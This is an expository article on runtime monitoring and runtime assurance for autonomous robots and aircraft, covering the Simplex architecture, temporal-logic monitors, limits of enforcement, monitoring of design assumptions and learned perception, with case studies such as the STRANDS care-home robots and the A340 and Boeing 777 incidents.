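# Runtime monitoring as an alternative to pre-deployment verification of autonomous systems

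## Why some systems are checked in operation and not only before

Runtime monitoring means checking a machine's behaviour while it operates, usually with a way to intervene when that behaviour becomes dangerous. The more familiar practice is to check the machine before releasing it. This works well for a lift or a thermostat, but less well for autonomous systems, which choose and carry out actions without direct human instruction for each one. Engineers in aviation and robotics have therefore proposed monitoring these systems in operation, some to supplement earlier checks and others to partly replace them.

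An autonomous system receives a goal and works out how to reach it in a place its makers cannot predict. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024), written for a working group of the IEEE's robotics society, classes an assembly-line robot as automated rather than autonomous, however intelligent its software. The plant controls the robot's surroundings so strictly that its makers can predict every decision.

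Henry, for example, was a wheeled robot with a laser scanner in its base and two depth cameras, stationed in the reception of the Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a large care home for elderly people in Vienna. Robots of its type guided visitors there, gave residents information and assisted in walking therapy. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) report in *The STRANDS Project* that their robots worked for a combined 104 days over four deployments, two in the care home and two as security patrols in offices. The longest run in the care home lasted just over 15 days. Roboticists use the term long-term autonomy for a machine's operation over weeks to years in a changing environment with little human help.

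Four terms, often confused, describe what one might want to establish about Henry. *Verification* determines whether the system meets its stated requirements. Suppose one requirement is that Henry never drives into the area at the head of the stairs. Engineers might prove this from a mathematical description of the software. They might also use model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution of that description, or test the robot many times. If they finish before Henry starts work, this is pre-deployment verification. *Validation* determines whether the requirements were the right ones. Henry could meet all of them and still drive too fast for the people it accompanies. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) phrase the two questions as "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?"

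In *certification*, an independent body determines whether the robot complies with the regulations. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, stress that this is a legal assessment and not a scientific one. A certificate records that the law may treat Henry as safe enough, but it does not guarantee that Henry is safe. *Assurance*, finally, is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system will behave acceptably. The computer scientist John Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, divides the case for certifying a system into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For Henry, the claim might be that it will not knock residents over, and the evidence might be test logs. If the logs came from an empty corridor, the argument would have to show why they support the claim when the same corridor is crowded at lunchtime.

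*Runtime verification* does some of the checking while Henry is operating. A monitor reads the trace, the recorded sequence of states or events from one run, and reports whether a formally stated property holds, has failed or remains undecided.

### What defeats verification in advance

In the STRANDS project, Hawes and colleagues considered it impossible to write a navigation algorithm that could handle every situation a service robot would meet. They confined the robots to a hand-built map of routes and marked some areas as forbidden, but the robots still got stuck, for instance when people walked in front of them. So the team added a layer that watched for navigation failures and tried recovery behaviours in turn, such as waiting and retrying, reversing along the path just travelled, or asking passers-by for help by screen and voice. In the two deployments of 2015, this layer logged 2,288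 recovery attempts, of which 900 succeeded. A single jam could produce several failed attempts before one worked, so the robots recovered from jams more often than these figures suggest. Recovery was especially difficult on carpet, where driving the motors harder worked 16 times out of 263.

Verification before deployment usually relies on a model of the robot and its surroundings, and engineers cannot model conditions they have not thought of. Leahy and colleagues call these "unknown unknowns" and add that the robot may itself change its environment. Yet existing certification practice often assumes, as Fisher and colleagues explain, that the hazards form a finite set, that engineers can identify them beforehand, and that the set stays fixed for the life of the system.

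Engineers traditionally give each hazard its own mechanism for detecting it, isolating its effects and recovering. Joseph Sifakis and David Harel think this method doesn't work for autonomous systems. Their paper *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2022) cites a catalogue of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, and these can occur in many combinations. Checking each machine separately also doesn't show how a group of them will behave. In their example, four cars reach a four-way stop together, and all four wait forever because each obeys the right-of-way rule.

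Learned components are especially hard to verify before deployment. Many robots now use foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data, to interpret scenes and plan actions. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that there are severe problems in scaling formal verification to such networks and in specifying what to verify. A good benchmark score does not help much, because it measures the model alone and not the whole robot. The scaling problem predates these models. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) traces runtime monitoring partly to the combinatorial explosion of states that model checking faces in any complex system. A monitor checks only the current run, so it scales much better but gives a weaker guarantee.

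Systems are also checked in operation because they and their surroundings can change after deployment. Yan, Sun and colleagues argue in *Towards Long-term Autonomy* (2022) that service robots with long working lives need to learn on site as they work. Some robots already learn after delivery. In *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), the robot company Astribot describes how it retrains the control policies of its household robots on records of their own attempts, with human corrections where needed. The rest of the software keeps calling those policies through the same interface, but a proof about the old policy does not carry over to the new one. Rushby notes that even unchanged software can become outdated because the world it was written for changes.

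The remaining obstacle is writing the requirements. People expect a human carer to do what is reasonable, which Leahy and colleagues observe is hard to specify. A care robot that has correctly identified a patient's need must still decide how to explain it, whether to encourage the patient to take part, and whom else to involve. Monitoring helps only partly, since a monitor needs a written rule just as a proof does. But engineers can choose the few rules they know how to write, such as a minimum distance, and enforce those.

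Testing cannot fully make up for all this, because no affordable test campaign lasts long enough to cover the rarest and worst failures.

### The basic arrangement

Most runtime schemes share a layout that engineers often call runtime assurance. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha in 2001. On a robot like Henry, it would work as follows.

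The primary controller is the complex navigation software that nobody has fully verified. Several times a second it generates a command for the wheels. The monitor checks the robot's state, and sometimes the command as well, against a rule about, say, distance to people. If the robot is not at risk of breaking the rule, the command goes through unchanged. If it is at risk, a switch can disconnect the primary controller and hand control to a fallback controller, a far simpler program that might only brake. Alternatively, a safety filter can keep the primary controller connected and alter its command, perhaps by lowering the speed. Once the risk has passed, the primary controller may regain control.

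Hobbs and colleagues define the mechanism as a function that takes the current state *x* and the desired command *u*<sub>des</sub> and computes the actual command *u*<sub>act</sub>. Its first priority is to keep the system within its safety constraints, and its second is to keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as those constraints allow. The calculation does not depend on how the primary controller arrived at *u*<sub>des</sub>, so the primary controller can be a neural network or a person.

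In one well-documented case, the monitored controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in service for less than two years, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery did not require any information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

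### What engineers must still verify first

Runtime monitoring still requires a good deal of verification, but of different components. The standards body ASTM International describes the layout for drones in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The monitor, the switch, the fallback and an "input manager", which checks incoming data before the other parts use it, must each reach the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. Only the primary controller is exempt from this requirement.

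*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies this approach to a real robot, a small four-wheeled machine for inspecting nuclear sites. Its navigation software uses the same standard methods for localisation and path planning as Henry's did, and the researchers left it unverified. They added a small rule-based program alongside it to enforce a single requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres. They model-checked the program's decisions against a formal version of that requirement, used a second tool to verify how the program connects to the robot, and then tested the result in simulation and in the laboratory.

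Benjumea and colleagues exclude from their proof low-level sensor processing, the middleware that carries messages between components, and the safety of the system as a whole. If the laser scanner misses a glass door, the verified program receives no signal to stop the robot. Model checking also cannot show that five centimetres is the right distance for a robot travelling at a given speed. That distance has to be validated before the robot enters the plant.

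Engineers hope that if the safety argument rests on the gate between the primary controller and the motors, they can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that one common gate design does not allow this. Suppose the gate tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits an unsafe one 5 per cent of the time. A controller that proposes another action after each refusal has many chances to get an unsafe one through, even if it was not designed to defeat the gate. If all *k* of its proposals are unsafe and the tests err independently, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 40 per cent for ten proposals and 92 per cent for fifty. The paper's remedy is to certify a whole set of permitted actions at once, so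 that the error rate is the chance that the set contains *any* unsafe action. The method also requires that the controller have no other route to the motors and that engineers certify the fallback at design time.

A monitor can detect that a car's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should, but Leahy and colleagues point out that it cannot choose between braking earlier in future, stopping altogether and driving only in less hazardous conditions. Engineers have to choose the fallback and verify it. The fallback must also come in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robot safety, treats detection as useless once safe intervention is no longer feasible.

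### Replacement or supplement

ASTM describes its own method, runtime assurance, as "an alternative to design-time assurance" in one passage, and in another as either an alternative or something to use in combination with it. Researchers are similarly divided over how little one may know about the primary controller, although all of those discussed here would still verify the monitor and the fallback.

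Sifakis and Harel go furthest towards replacing pre-deployment verification with runtime monitoring. For hazards that are hard to predict, they envisage engineers relying on runtime assurance instead of designing a separate defence for each one. They still want engineers to build the trusted components from models and validate them, and they regard simulation and testing as the only realistic way to judge a complete system.

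Hobbs and colleagues make a practical case for runtime assurance, calling it a "near-term certification path" for controllers that existing standards do not fit. The safety mechanism gets no harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complex. They say an assured mechanism keeps the system safe whatever the primary controller does, but they also warn that it does not substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller. The likely reason is that the guarantee depends on a model of the physical system, and they write that it is invalid where the real machine departs significantly from that model. If the primary controller seldom comes near the safety limits, safety seldom depends on the model's accuracy.

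Rushby had staked out a more cautious position in 2008. Runtime methods should not replace prior assurance, but they can carry part of the burden of certification. Rushby writes the safety argument as a theorem,

*A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>n</sub>, *S* ⊢ *R*

which reads: under assumptions *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>n</sub>, system *S* satisfies requirement *R*. Engineers construct the argument beforehand. Some of its assumptions concern conditions that will only show themselves in operation, and a monitor can check many of those as the system runs, so that part of the evidence arrives after deployment. Rushby was thinking of aircraft software, where traditional methods already worked so well that accidents seldom happened under the conditions the designers had anticipated. A care-home robot with a learned controller starts from a much weaker position, and for such a machine the monitor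 would have to carry more of the load than Rushby had in mind.

Recent work mostly agrees with Rushby. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) holds that safeguards used after delivery should maintain and revise the evidence gathered before it, and Zheng and colleagues' runtime layer uses thresholds from testing and constraints from verification. Regulators have not settled the question. When ASTM issued its standard in 2021, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with unverified complex functions. According to *GURU*, the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still developing a joint standard for learned components in aviation in November 2026.

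Michael Fisher of the University of Manchester dissents most sharply. In the talk *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, given to fellow researchers, Fisher (2021) called one approach "far too popular": build an autonomous system, let it act freely, and use runtime verification to flag anything bad. Fisher objects to the lack of work beforehand, above all on why the system decides as it does, and not to monitors themselves. The same talk recommends monitors for low-level control, and Fisher's 2018 paper with Collins and others proposes a robot that checks during operation whether it is still within the bounds of its certificate.

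That complaint applies most strongly to a monitor that raises an alarm without a verified response to follow it. It applies less to the nuclear inspection robot, whose stopping rule went through model checking first, but it still has some force there. A robot like Henry could keep a safe distance from every wall and resident while leading a visitor to the wrong ward, and a distance monitor would not detect the mistake.

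## Which requirements a monitor can check

For a monitor to catch Henry leading a visitor to the wrong ward, engineers would have to write the rule about wards in a form that a program can evaluate after every event. Some requirements never produce a verdict, however long the monitor runs, and others produce one that the monitor can do nothing about.

### From a sentence to a verdict

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) uses a simulated robot with an arm on a wheeled base. One software package drives the base and another plans the arm's movements. Neither has complete information about the other, so the arm can swing out while the robot is driving. To prevent this, one of the paper's rules forbids the robot from starting a new arm movement while it is on its way to a destination.

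To build a monitor for this rule, engineers first pick out the facts it depends on and define each one so that it is either true or false at any moment. *Arm_request* is true when some program asks for an arm movement. *Navigation_active* is true from the moment the navigation software accepts a destination until it reports that the trip has ended. The rule then becomes a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of states that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977:

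**G**(arm_request → ¬navigation_active)

The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". **G**, for "globally", requires the part in brackets to hold at every point of the run. The logic also has **F** for "now or at some later point" and **U** for "until".

A program then translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as events arrive. For this rule, an automaton that reads the robot's events directly needs three states: parked, driving and violated. It moves from parked to driving when the navigation software accepts a destination, and back when the trip ends. An arm request has no effect while the robot is parked, but during a trip it moves the automaton to the violated state, which it can't leave.

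Paltrinieri and Ferrando ran a scenario in which the robot folds its arm, sets off on a five-metre drive, and then receives a request to unfold the arm on the way. Without any enforcement, the trace looks like this:

| Event | State after the event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A program asks the arm to fold | parked | undecided |
| The navigation software accepts a destination | driving | undecided |
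| A program asks the arm to unfold | violated | violated |
| The robot arrives | violated | violated |

If the request to unfold had come after the robot arrived, the verdict would have stayed undecided. It would never have become "satisfied", because the robot could still break the rule on its next trip.

Most of the difficulty is in writing the formula. A companion rule lets the robot set off only if its arm is in one of two compact poses, but the two rules together still allow the arm to move during a drive. Suppose one program commands the folded arm to unfold while the robot is parked, and a fraction of a second later another program sends a destination. The arm is still folded when the destination arrives, so both formulas hold, and the arm unfolds as the robot drives off. Preventing this would require a further condition that no arm movement is in progress when a trip begins.

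AI models can now draft such formulas from written documentation. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to check every draft for things like correct syntax, contradictions and a link back to the original requirement. A formula could pass all of those checks and still have a gap like the one above. Monitors that engineers write for the assumptions behind a proof, or for rules of ethical conduct, could have similar gaps.

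### Why some rules stay undecided

The three verdicts have exact definitions, which Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart set out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011). Given the trace so far, a formula is

- *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the trace would satisfy it,
- *violated* if no possible continuation would satisfy it,
- *undecided* in all other cases.

One example is the rule that a robot must not drive until it has folded its arm, written ¬drive **U** folded. If the robot drives first, it has permanently broken the rule. If it folds the arm first, it has permanently satisfied the rule, and engineers can switch the monitor off. Before either event, any answer from a monitor limited to "true" and "false" could turn out wrong.

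Bauer and colleagues also show how to generate the monitor automatically. Their method builds two automata from the formula, one accepting the infinite runs that satisfy it and the other accepting those that violate it. It marks the states in each automaton from which some continuation would still be accepted. The monitor feeds every event to both automata. Its verdict is "violated" when the automaton for satisfying runs can no longer be in a marked state, "satisfied" when the same is true of the automaton for violating runs, and "undecided" otherwise. The monitor therefore reports a violation at the earliest event that makes it unavoidable, which may come before the harm.

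In the worst case, the size of such a monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but when Bauer and colleagues tried the method on 97 formulas from a published collection of real specifications, the useful monitors had only about as many states as their formulas had symbols. However, 43 of the 97 formulas produced a monitor with a single state, which always returned "undecided".

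"Every request is eventually answered", or **G**(request → **F** answer) in temporal logic, has the same problem. No finite trace can show that the rule has been satisfied or violated. If a resident asks Henry for help at noon and Henry has not responded by midnight, it has not yet violated the rule, because it could still respond at one in the morning. Even a year of answering every request would not satisfy the rule, because the next request could go unanswered forever.

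The old distinction in computer science between safety and liveness properties matters in practice for monitoring. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up in a finite trace. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite trace can violate it. Bauer and colleagues prove that monitors are useful for more than safety properties, contrary to what people often conclude. The folding rule is one example, since a finite trace can show that the robot has satisfied it.

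They also give a formula for which a verdict always remains possible, but some violations and some successes never show up in a finite trace. For Henry, it could mean that the robot must either keep to the marked routes and the lift until it docks, or keep to the marked routes forever. If Henry docks without having left both the routes and the lift, the monitor reports success. If it leaves both before docking, the monitor reports a violation. But the monitor never reaches a verdict if Henry sits in the lift forever, which breaks the rule, or patrols the marked routes forever, which satisfies it. A long run without an alarm is at least some evidence that a safety property holds, but it may not be evidence that Henry is following a rule like this one.

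### Adding a deadline

Engineers can often make a liveness property checkable by a monitor by adding a time limit. An incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London shows how this could help.

An Airbus A340 flying to London had two computers that automatically moved fuel from its other tanks to the four that fed the engines. At 19:34 on 7 February 2005, the transfers stopped. Almost eight hours later, one engine ran out of fuel. A second began to lose power a few minutes afterwards and recovered when the pilots opened the valves that let the engines share fuel. They diverted to Amsterdam and landed on three engines. There was enough fuel on board to reach London, according to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the Incident to Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (2007). The computer in charge had lost the outputs that controlled the transfers and triggered the warnings, but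 it stayed in charge, perhaps because the other computer was in worse condition. A backup sensor system could produce its own low-fuel signal, but the warning computer disregarded that signal because one of the fuel computers was still working.

Rushby argues that monitoring the fuel computers against their own detailed requirements would not have helped, because those requirements were faulty. The relevant requirement was a higher-level one, that the system should pump fuel to where the engines need it. Without a time limit, this is a liveness property, and a monitor could never have reported a violation during the flight, because the pumps might still have started. Rushby proposes requiring the pumps to activate at least once per hour. This is a safety property, because an hour without pumping is a finite trace that violates it. A monitor for it would have raised an alarm by about 20:34,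 nearly seven hours before the engine failed.

That alarm would have depended on where the monitor got its data. Rushby notes that the computer in charge was still issuing correct commands, which never reached the pumps. A monitor that read only those commands would have found nothing wrong, so the monitor would have had to observe the pumps or the fuel levels. It would also have needed its own connection to the cockpit. The AAIB recommended that regulators require a low-fuel warning for each tank that feeds an engine, independent of the system that controls and measures the fuel.

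The time limit is also a new design decision, because nothing dangerous happens at the sixty-first minute. If engineers set the limit too short, the monitor will raise false alarms during stretches when no transfer is due, and if they set it too long, the crew will have less time to respond.

### Measuring how close a run came

Signal temporal logic can express how close the robot came to violating a requirement, which a verdict of "violated" or "not yet violated" does not show. It extends temporal logic by allowing time limits on operators, so that "the pumps activate within the next hour" becomes **F**<sub>[0, 60 min]</sub> pump_on, and by allowing basic statements to compare a measured quantity with a threshold, such as *d* ≥ 2 for a distance of at least two metres.

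Every formula then has a number attached to it, the robustness margin. For *d* ≥ 2 at a single moment, the margin is *d* − 2. For a rule that must hold throughout a run, it is the smallest margin at any moment:

margin of **G**(*d* ≥ 2) = min<sub>*t*</sub> (*d*(*t*) − 2)

Suppose Henry passes a resident and its scanner measures distances of 4.1, 3.0, 2.6 and 3.4 metres. The margins are 2.1, 1.0, 0.6 and 1.4 metres, and the margin for the whole run is the smallest of these, 0.6 metres. If the closest approach had been 1.7 metres, the margin would have been −0.3 metres, and Henry would have broken the rule. For "eventually", the run's margin is the largest one instead, since the condition only has to hold once. When two conditions must both hold, the combined margin is the smaller of the two.

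The margin also shows how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. With 0.6 metres to spare, a scanner error of at most 10 centimetres could not have caused the monitor to miss a violation at any of those four readings, but a violation could have occurred between them. If the readings are one second apart, a person moving at 1.5 metres per second could step 0.75 metres closer and back again between two readings, briefly reducing the distance from 2.6 metres to 1.85.

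Margins are harder to interpret when a rule combines different quantities. If Henry must keep two metres away and stay below a certain speed, the smaller of 0.6 metres and 0.1 metres per second has no physical meaning. Engineers have to put the two on a common scale, and the result depends on the scale they choose.

Distance and speed limits are among the requirements that robot monitors most commonly check. Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, explain that developers can only estimate before deployment whether a robot will keep to these limits, so it may still come too close to someone. They added monitors for such limits to robots in an automated manufacturing competition. For some rules, a monitor that accurately measures the current state will still detect a problem too late to prevent a violation. A drone with 30 per cent of its battery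 left has not broken a rule against running out of power, but it may already be too far away to get home. They propose monitors that use a model of the battery to predict such violations.

### Detecting a violation and preventing it

A monitor that detects a violation still needs a way to intervene. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only halt the program.

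Schneider considers a monitor that can only halt a program. It observes a single run, so it can enforce only rules that can be judged one run at a time. Because it cannot observe future events, it must halt the program once the trace breaks the rule, even if the next few events would have corrected the violation, since the program might stop before they happen. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of events. Any rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property, so this kind of monitor cannot enforce liveness.

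Halting also fails to enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If a monitor halts the program, time still passes and the user keeps waiting. If the limit is a number of program steps instead of seconds, halting does enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps. Rushby's hourly rule for the fuel pumps also concerns elapsed time, so halting cannot enforce it. A monitor can detect that an hour has passed without pumping, but shutting down the fuel computer will not pump the fuel.

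Later theorists made this more precise by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time and the movement of other people. "Henry is never within two metres of a person" is a safety property that a monitor on Henry can check but not enforce, because a resident can walk up to a stationary robot. "Henry does not drive while a person is within two metres" is a rule about Henry's own movement, so a monitor can enforce it, apart from the distance Henry needs to brake.

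A monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert its own, rather than only halt the program, is called an *edit automaton*. Theorists have proved that edit automata can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. For example, a rule might require that a customer who pays eventually receives the service. A monitor that can only halt the seller's program cannot guarantee this, because a halted program delivers nothing. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the seller provides the service and then release it, so that either both happen or neither does.

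This works because a payment can be delayed, but many of a robot's actions can't be, and once a gripper has opened, a monitor can't stop the box from falling. In Paltrinieri and Ferrando's second scenario, a robot picks up a box, and two metres into its drive a program sends a request to open the gripper. Without the monitor, the robot drops the box, but when the monitor is running, the gripper stays closed and the robot drives on to its destination.

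Their monitor suppresses and inserts messages, and its response depends on how far an action has progressed. If a request breaks a rule before the arm or gripper has accepted it, the monitor suppresses the request and sends back a refusal, so that the program that sent it isn't left waiting for a reply. Once the arm's controller has accepted a request, the monitor has to insert a cancellation, because suppressing messages would leave the arm moving while the other programs stopped receiving updates about it.

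All of this assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant action. In one of Schneider's examples, a program must not send messages after reading a file. The rule works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep in the system. For the arm, engineers would have to find every program that can command its motors.

### What monitoring costs on a robot

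These experiments used ROSMonitoring, a tool for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used software platform through which the parts of a robot exchange messages. In *ROSMonitoring*, Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) describe how the tool intercepts messages between two parts. It renames the channel on which one part sends its messages, so the other no longer receives them directly. The monitor listens on the renamed channel and passes acceptable messages on to the original one. A separate program, the oracle, evaluates the rule and returns the verdict, so engineers can change the logic in which they write their rules without rebuilding the monitor.

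In a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, Ferrando and colleagues used the tool to discard driving commands with a speed setting above 10 for turns or 15 for straight lines. They chose these limits by testing, to keep the rover from rolling over. That version of the tool could monitor only streams of messages. Saadat, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) extended it to exchanges in which one part of the robot sends a request and another replies. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's version covers longer tasks, such as driving to a destination, which a program can track and cancel.

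The delay was measured on a task chosen to finish almost instantly, computing a short list of Fibonacci numbers. Across 7,600 combinations of settings, the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor as without it. In the largest test, 400 tasks took 8.8 seconds with the monitor and 0.9 seconds without it, a difference of about 20 milliseconds per task. For a single pair of programs, the extra time was usually between 5 and 8 milliseconds per task and did not increase as the tasks went on.

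The slowdown looks severe mainly because the tasks were so short. An extra 20 milliseconds would add only 0.2 per cent to a ten-second drive. But the delay could be longer on a working robot. The oracle in the test approved every message without evaluating a rule, and evaluating one could take more time. The tasks also ran one at a time. A working robot may run several at once, and their messages would queue for the monitor's single connection to the oracle. Paltrinieri and Ferrando conclude that the tool needs optimising before it can handle many short or frequent tasks.

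Most of this overhead comes from enforcement, because each message must wait for a verdict. A monitor that only detects violations can read a copy of each message while the original continues. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) tested ROSMonitoring on a remote inspection robot and found negligible overhead. It also cites earlier experiments in which the tool added almost no overhead when engineers used it to detect failures rather than enforce correct behaviour.

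### Requirements that compare several runs

A monitor cannot check some requirements even with a perfect sensor, no delay and full control over the robot, because they depend on more than one possible run. Suppose Henry can read residents' medical records, and the care home requires that nobody watching Henry in the corridor can learn anything about a resident's health. One morning Henry stops at room 12 for ten minutes. The trace records the stop and its length, but whether the stop revealed anything depends on what Henry would have done if the resident's record had been different. If Henry would have stopped for ten minutes whatever the record contained, an observer learns nothing from the stop.

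Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. Schneider's example is the flow of information inside a program. Whether one value reveals another depends on the values that both take in other possible runs. Equal treatment is also a hyperproperty. To establish that Henry helps visitors equally promptly whatever language they speak, one has to compare how quickly it helps speakers of different languages in the same circumstances. A year of logs may contain enough similar encounters to provide some evidence, but a monitor that judges each run separately cannot check the requirement.

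Engineers can sometimes substitute a stricter rule that does apply to single runs. Schneider observes that monitors meant to prevent information flow work this way. The care home could forbid Henry to visit a resident's room after opening that resident's medical record. A monitor can enforce that rule, and Henry's movements could then no longer depend on what it had read about the resident. But the rule also blocks visits that would have revealed nothing and some that the resident needs, such as bringing a drink to someone who needs one every two hours, according to the record.

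## Detecting when design assumptions or learned components fail

A monitor can also check the conditions that a safety argument depends on, which may fail well before the robot breaks any rule. Suppose engineers have proved that Henry will never drive into the area at the top of the stairs. The proof might assume that Henry can stop within 40 centimetres and locate itself to within 10. If a cleaner polishes the floor and Henry now needs 60 centimetres to stop, the proof no longer applies, even if Henry does not go near the stairs for weeks.

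### Assumptions as things to monitor

Rushby prefers a theorem with listed assumptions, *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>n</sub>, to a looser argument in which engineers qualify their conclusions with words like "presumably", because with a theorem they must write down each doubt as a separate statement. They can then ask what evidence supports the statement, when it might be false, and what would happen if it were. They can often have a monitor check it as well. For Henry's brakes, the monitor would compare the length of each stop with the 40 centimetres in the proof.

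A violated assumption does not always lead to an accident. The proof shows that the assumptions are enough for safety, not that Henry always needs all of them. For example, a long stopping distance is harmless in an empty corridor. Rushby suggests responses ranging from logging the violation to starting a recovery.

Some assumptions are hard to check because the monitor would have to identify which of its own information sources are wrong. Rushby's example is a Boeing 777 that left Perth for Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005. As it climbed through 38,000 feet, the pilots' displays showed it close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 knots to 158. The crew flew back to Perth manually and landed safely.

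The false data came from a unit that used six accelerometers to measure the aircraft's motion. In Rushby's account, the unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure assumed that at most one was faulty. Rushby argues that no monitor could have checked this assumption directly, because it is not always possible to tell which components are faulty.

The official account, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), differs in an important detail. Accelerometer 5 failed in June 2001 and could still produce falsely high readings, but the unit detected the fault, recorded it and stopped using that accelerometer. When accelerometer 6 failed four years later, a hidden software error let the unit use accelerometer 5 again, and the upset began about a second afterwards. The assumption that failed was that the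 unit would keep ignoring a sensor it had already identified as bad. A monitor with access to the fault record could probably have checked that assumption if it had been written down. Rushby's point still applies to sensors with undetected faults.

The manufacturer found four other cases in which two accelerometers had failed in a unit of this type, and none led to reports of false output. Most failed accelerometers read zero, which does much less harm than a high reading. During the Perth flight, the main flight computer also checked the unit's data against a backup unit that had its own accelerometers, and the ATSB found that this made the first pitching motion less severe. FlightGlobal reported that US regulators later told airlines to reinstall older software.

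Rushby suggests detecting unanticipated problems by monitoring whether the software behaves as it did in testing. During the tests, a tool records which relations between variables always hold and in what order the program passes certain points in its code. In operation, any departure from this record raises an alarm. Engineers should not derive the record from the code itself, because any mistaken assumption in the code would then become part of the record. An alarm may only mean that the tests left out a harmless situation, so logging it is often the best response.

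### One model for the proof and the monitor

Engineers who have written an assumption formally for a proof can reuse it in a monitor. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) does this for a cruise-control program that decides when a car should accelerate or brake. The program relies on four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating.

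The researchers wanted to prove that once the car has believed conditions to be safe, it will always eventually either believe so again or be braking. Without any assumptions about the surroundings, the model checker had to consider all 16 combinations of the four facts after every action. It explored 4,906 states in about half an hour. The researchers then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. This excluded six of the 16 combinations and reduced the proof to 1,677 states and just over eight minutes.

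The same formal description is also used to generate a monitor, which checks whether the description allows each event as the car drives. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues changed the program so that it no longer overrode the driver. The property is false for the changed program in general, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from ever braking. The proof still succeeded because the property is true under the two assumptions. In the simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash, and the monitor reported the broken assumption as soon as the driver accelerated. If the monitor reports a broken assumption during testing, engineers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. After deployment, the car would have to hand control to a person or a failsafe system.

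This monitor compares the description with the car's internal representation of the road and the driver. If the perception software misses a lorry ahead and reports a clear road, every event may still fit the description, and the monitor will not raise an alarm. The proof therefore also assumes that perception is correct, which is difficult to state precisely when the perception software is a neural network.

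### Learning when to trust a perception network

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges et al., 2021) studies this problem using TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network for steering aircraft on the ground. TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline. The researchers did not know which images Boeing had trained it on, so they could not require new images to resemble the training images.

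One study used simulation to find the conditions in which a neural network can reliably steer an aircraft. A program varies conditions such as the time of day, cloud, rain and the aircraft's starting position, and records whether the aircraft strays, for example by more than 2.5 metres for more than ten time steps. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that uses the conditions to predict when the aircraft will stray. The resulting monitor might warn that the network is unreliable in heavy rain, so that a human can take over the steering.

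The monitor may use only information that the aircraft can measure reliably in operation, which is much less than a simulator can supply. Torfah and colleagues suggest it may be better to leave out the camera images and the network's own output, since the monitor is supposed to check whether they can be trusted. The warning must also come early enough for a handover, so they label each stretch of simulated data by what happens some steps later, and choose the number of steps based on how long the handover takes. The monitor still cannot account for conditions that nobody varied in the simulation, such as glare from a wet runway.

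### What to measure on a learned robot

The relevant conditions are harder to list for a robot that folds towels. Many such robots learn from human demonstrations. A network, the *policy*, takes in camera images and outputs a plan for the next several movements. The robot carries out the first few, and then the policy outputs a new plan. Monitors for these policies usually calculate a score that should rise when the robot is about to fail.

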